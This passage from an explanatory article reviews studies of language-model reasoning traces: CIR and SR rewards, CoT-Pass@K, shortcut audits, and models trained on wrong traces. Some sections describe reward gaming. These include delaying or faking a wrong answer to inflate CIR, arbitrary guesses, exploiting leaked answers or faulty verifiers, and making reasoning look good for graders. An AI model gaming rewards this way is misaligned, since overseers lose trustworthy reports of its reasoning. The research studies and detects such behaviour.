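The researchers suspected that the model did not need reasoning for these tasks, so they trained it again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces scored 5 points lower than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points higher. Outcome training had therefore produced traces with low CIR and SR mainly on tasks where traces did not help.

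Results on harder mathematics support this explanation. On the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, the same outcome reward raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size may also matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for a 7-billion-parameter model. The study did not include larger models.

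### Example traces and extra rewards

The first remedy was to show the model some good traces before reinforcement learning. The researchers had a stronger model, o3-mini, write explanations as if for a student for eight tasks on which both scores had fallen close to zero. They then trained the small model to imitate the explanations, but not the final answers that followed them. The table shows approximate scores after the subsequent outcome training.

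| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples clearly improved accuracy. It ended at about 30% without examples and at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Some of this gain may come from methods the model copied from o3-mini rather than from better use of its own reasoning.

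The second remedy needs no example traces. It adds one of the measures to the outcome reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the program calculated CIR from ten cuts per trace. Training on either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy was close to that from training on the outcome reward alone. Three further runs with the CIR reward gave similar results, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. Because of the cost of calling the reader model, the researchers did not repeat the SR runs. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded, neither reward reliably raised accuracy.

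The best weights, α = 1 and β = 1, were surprisingly high. With α = 1, a wrong answer after a sufficient trace earns as much as a right answer after an insufficient one. Accuracy still held up, which suggests that correct answers and sufficient traces seldom conflicted as goals on these tasks.

### How a model could raise its scores

The coat example shows one weakness of CIR as a reward. The model that stayed unsure until the last step scored 0.41, more than the model that made steady progress. Cuts after a model has settled on its answer add almost nothing to the average. A model that finds the answer halfway through its trace and spends the rest checking it therefore scores lower than one that reaches the answer in its final line. A model that knows the answer could raise its CIR by first arguing for a wrong one and correcting itself at the end.

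An arbitrary answer can also score well, because nobody can predict it before it appears. In one sample, the CIR-trained model has to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It lists about 40 unexplained numbers between 0 and 1,000, then answers 557, which is not among them. The outcome reward discourages such guesses because they are usually wrong, but it does not discourage delaying a right answer. Yu and colleagues report no test of whether the model delays its answers.

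The researchers anticipated that SR would encourage a model to repeat the question, so they rescored the traces with a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question. The models trained with the extra rewards still improved, so copying the question does not explain the whole gain. However, SR− was used only for evaluation, so training did not reward the models for getting around it. The researchers mention removing paraphrases only of the question, so SR− might still miss a reworded answer, such as "sixty-six".

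As of September 2026, OpenAI does not show the reasoning trace to automated graders during reinforcement learning, because rewarding the text can teach a model to make its reasoning look good without improving it.

Cutting the trace is only one way to test whether an answer depends on it. Other tests insert a mistake, reword the first part, or replace the whole trace with meaningless symbols. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to prefer traces that did well on one of these tests, then applied the others. Training for one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.

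Another test removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model and then checks whether its answer changes. On the logic questions, training on cut traces improved results on this test only 23% as much as training for it directly. A higher CIR might likewise reflect a change in how the model responds to cuts more than a change in how much its answers depend on the trace.

### Sufficient traces with false steps

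Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. Yu and colleagues present one trace as an example of the clearer, more detailed reasoning that outcome training produced on hard mathematics. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. It is a square of area 4.5 with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area, ½ × 6 × 1.5, also happens to be 4.5.

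A reader could follow this calculation to 4.5 without seeing the question, and the model may well have needed the calculation to reach that answer. The trace could therefore score highly on both measures, and it would earn the full outcome reward, even though it describes the wrong shape.

In a sample from the CIR-trained model, the conclusion contradicts the working. When asked how many ones the number 102,202,527 has in binary, the model writes out a string with 8 ones and then answers 16. The correct answer is 17. The trace is still more specific than the garbled one from the model trained without the extra reward.

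### Evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by Wen and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities, reaches a more favorable conclusion about outcome rewards. It responds to a puzzling result. Outcome training makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the untrained model often catches up or overtakes it when both get hundreds of attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

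The usual score for many attempts is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Wen's team objects that it counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

The team therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts meet both conditions, the score is

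$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose two of four attempts have the right answer, but only one of them also has correct reasoning. With *K* = 2, Pass@K is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@K is 0.50.

The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on mathematics using an outcome reward. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each trace several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K for every *K* up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which was released too late to be in the base model's training data. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that contained many physics problems.

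The paper also gives a formula for the argument, outlined in the first section, that sound reasoning collects more advantage. Let *c* be the share of traces with correct reasoning, α the chance that such a trace leads to the right answer, and β the chance that a faulty one does. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

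where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *c* = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.72 and faulty reasoning −0.48.

This depends on α being larger than β. Wen's team acknowledges that a bias in the model can make β larger than α, in which case training reinforces the faulty reasoning. α and β can also be equal. If a model can answer without its trace, the quality of the trace has little effect on the answer, so both average advantages are close to zero. This would explain why outcome training left so many traces vague in the Stanford experiments, and why it improved traces on hard mathematics, where the model benefited from reasoning through the problems.

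The two studies also measure different things. CoT-Pass@K tests whether the reasoning is valid, as far as a model can judge, but not whether the answer depended on it. CIR and SR do not test whether the steps are true. The studies also used models of very different sizes, with 32 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Even in the more favorable study, when Wen's team repeated the training, the model still produced flawed reasoning. After 180 steps it answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The share with correct reasoning rose slowly throughout training.

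### An audit of shortcuts

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* examined how often newer models reach right answers to difficult science questions by searching, guessing or checking a remembered candidate instead of doing the derivation that the question was meant to test. It found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers, depending on the model, including 21% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Kimi-K3.

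The audit defines shortcuts broadly. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. The solution is valid because a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the final multiplication proves the answer. The paper's objection is that this method bypasses the intended number theory.

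The audit used language models to find the shortcuts. On 300 solutions that PhD-level experts also checked, the models found 61% of the shortcuts the experts had marked, so the paper describes its rates as lower bounds. But its figures also imply that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions the models flagged, so the true rates could be lower or higher than reported.

When models were told to avoid shortcuts and allowed to give no answer on a set of hard mathematics problems, right answers that the judges flagged fell from 9.4% of all problems to 2.1%. Right answers that the judges accepted also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so the instruction made the models give up on some problems they could have solved properly.

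### Answers that come too early or too late

It may be easier to detect a shortcut from when a model settles on an answer than from what it writes. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models three ways to cheat at mathematics. In the first, the prompt included the right answer, presented as a Stanford professor's belief. In the second, each training question's index number was its right answer. In the third, the verifier also rewarded any answer divisible by 5. A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or the faulty verifier but failed without it.

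The researchers cut each trace after every step and measured the entropy of the answer the model would give at that point. Low entropy means the model has already settled on an answer. Entropy was usually low from the start in traces with shortcuts, whereas the model became certain gradually in traces without them. The table shows how well three methods detected shortcuts in the traces of a 3-billion-parameter model. The F1 score combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flagged traces that did contain shortcuts, and a perfect score is 1.

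| Opportunity | GPT-4o reads the trace | Sampled answers after cuts | Entropy after cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Answer as index number | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faulty verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Both methods that cut the trace found many shortcuts that GPT-4o judged plausible. The entropy method was about as accurate as sampling for the two shortcuts learned in training, and took roughly a tenth of the time. However, a capable model also reaches its answer early on easy questions, so an early answer doesn't prove cheating.

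Rewarding CIR would discourage early answers, but a very late answer can also be a bad sign. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely models were to reach the right answer from each point in a trace by having them continue from there 128 times. In some successful traces, the estimated chance stayed near zero almost to the end and then jumped. The researchers read such traces and found that the model had very often guessed, and sometimes wrote that it was guessing.

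Among traces that correctly answered AIME 2024 problems, late jumps occurred in 20% of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 14% of those from a 7-billion-parameter one, and none from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A lucky guess of this kind would earn the outcome reward, and it would also receive a high CIR because the final answer was improbable until the end of the trace.

The same study also tested whether part of a reasoning trace is sufficient. Bachmann's team gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the work. As little as 20% of the trace contained ideas that helped the weaker models solve some problems they had not solved before. This also worked across model families, with a small Qwen3 model benefiting from GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning.

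### Learning from traces that are wrong

Most of these studies relied on a language model to judge the reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) instead used artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. They trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, only on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations. The model still answered 58% of 23-operation problems correctly, but 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems had an invalid trace.

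More than half of those invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formatting mistakes but used a quantity that the problem did not call for. In one of the paper's problems, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still produces the right number. Checking only the arithmetic, as the chess researchers did in their school mathematics experiment, would not detect this error.

The team then trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they solved 82% of problems within their training range. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems they did little better than a model that always answers 0. Apparently, the models could still learn to do short calculations internally, but they didn't learn a method for long ones from the wrong traces.

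In an earlier experiment, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a grid. The training traces recorded each step of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether the model carried out the search correctly. The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. They then trained all the models further with an outcome reward. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as in training.

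| Mazes and training traces | Right paths | Valid traces among them | Right paths after outcome training | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops allowed, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops allowed, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

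The models trained on swapped traces found more correct paths than those trained on correct traces. A model trained without traces found the correct path in only 10% of the mazes without loops, so writing a trace helped even though it described a different maze. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the network more computation before it answers. Valmeekam's team suggests that consistent traces matter more than correct ones, because mixing a few swapped traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them did not.

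These models were trained only on mazes, and the validity test is strict, since one wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. The researchers report broadly similar results from training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained on language.

The outcome reward raised accuracy in all four cases but had no consistent effect on validity. On mazes without loops, nearly all traces that led to correct paths remained valid. On mazes with loops, the valid share fell by almost half as the model found more correct paths. In Wen's theory, the average advantage would have favored valid searches only if they led to a correct path more often than invalid ones did. Both models had learned from correct searches, so this training was not enough by itself to keep the reasoning valid.
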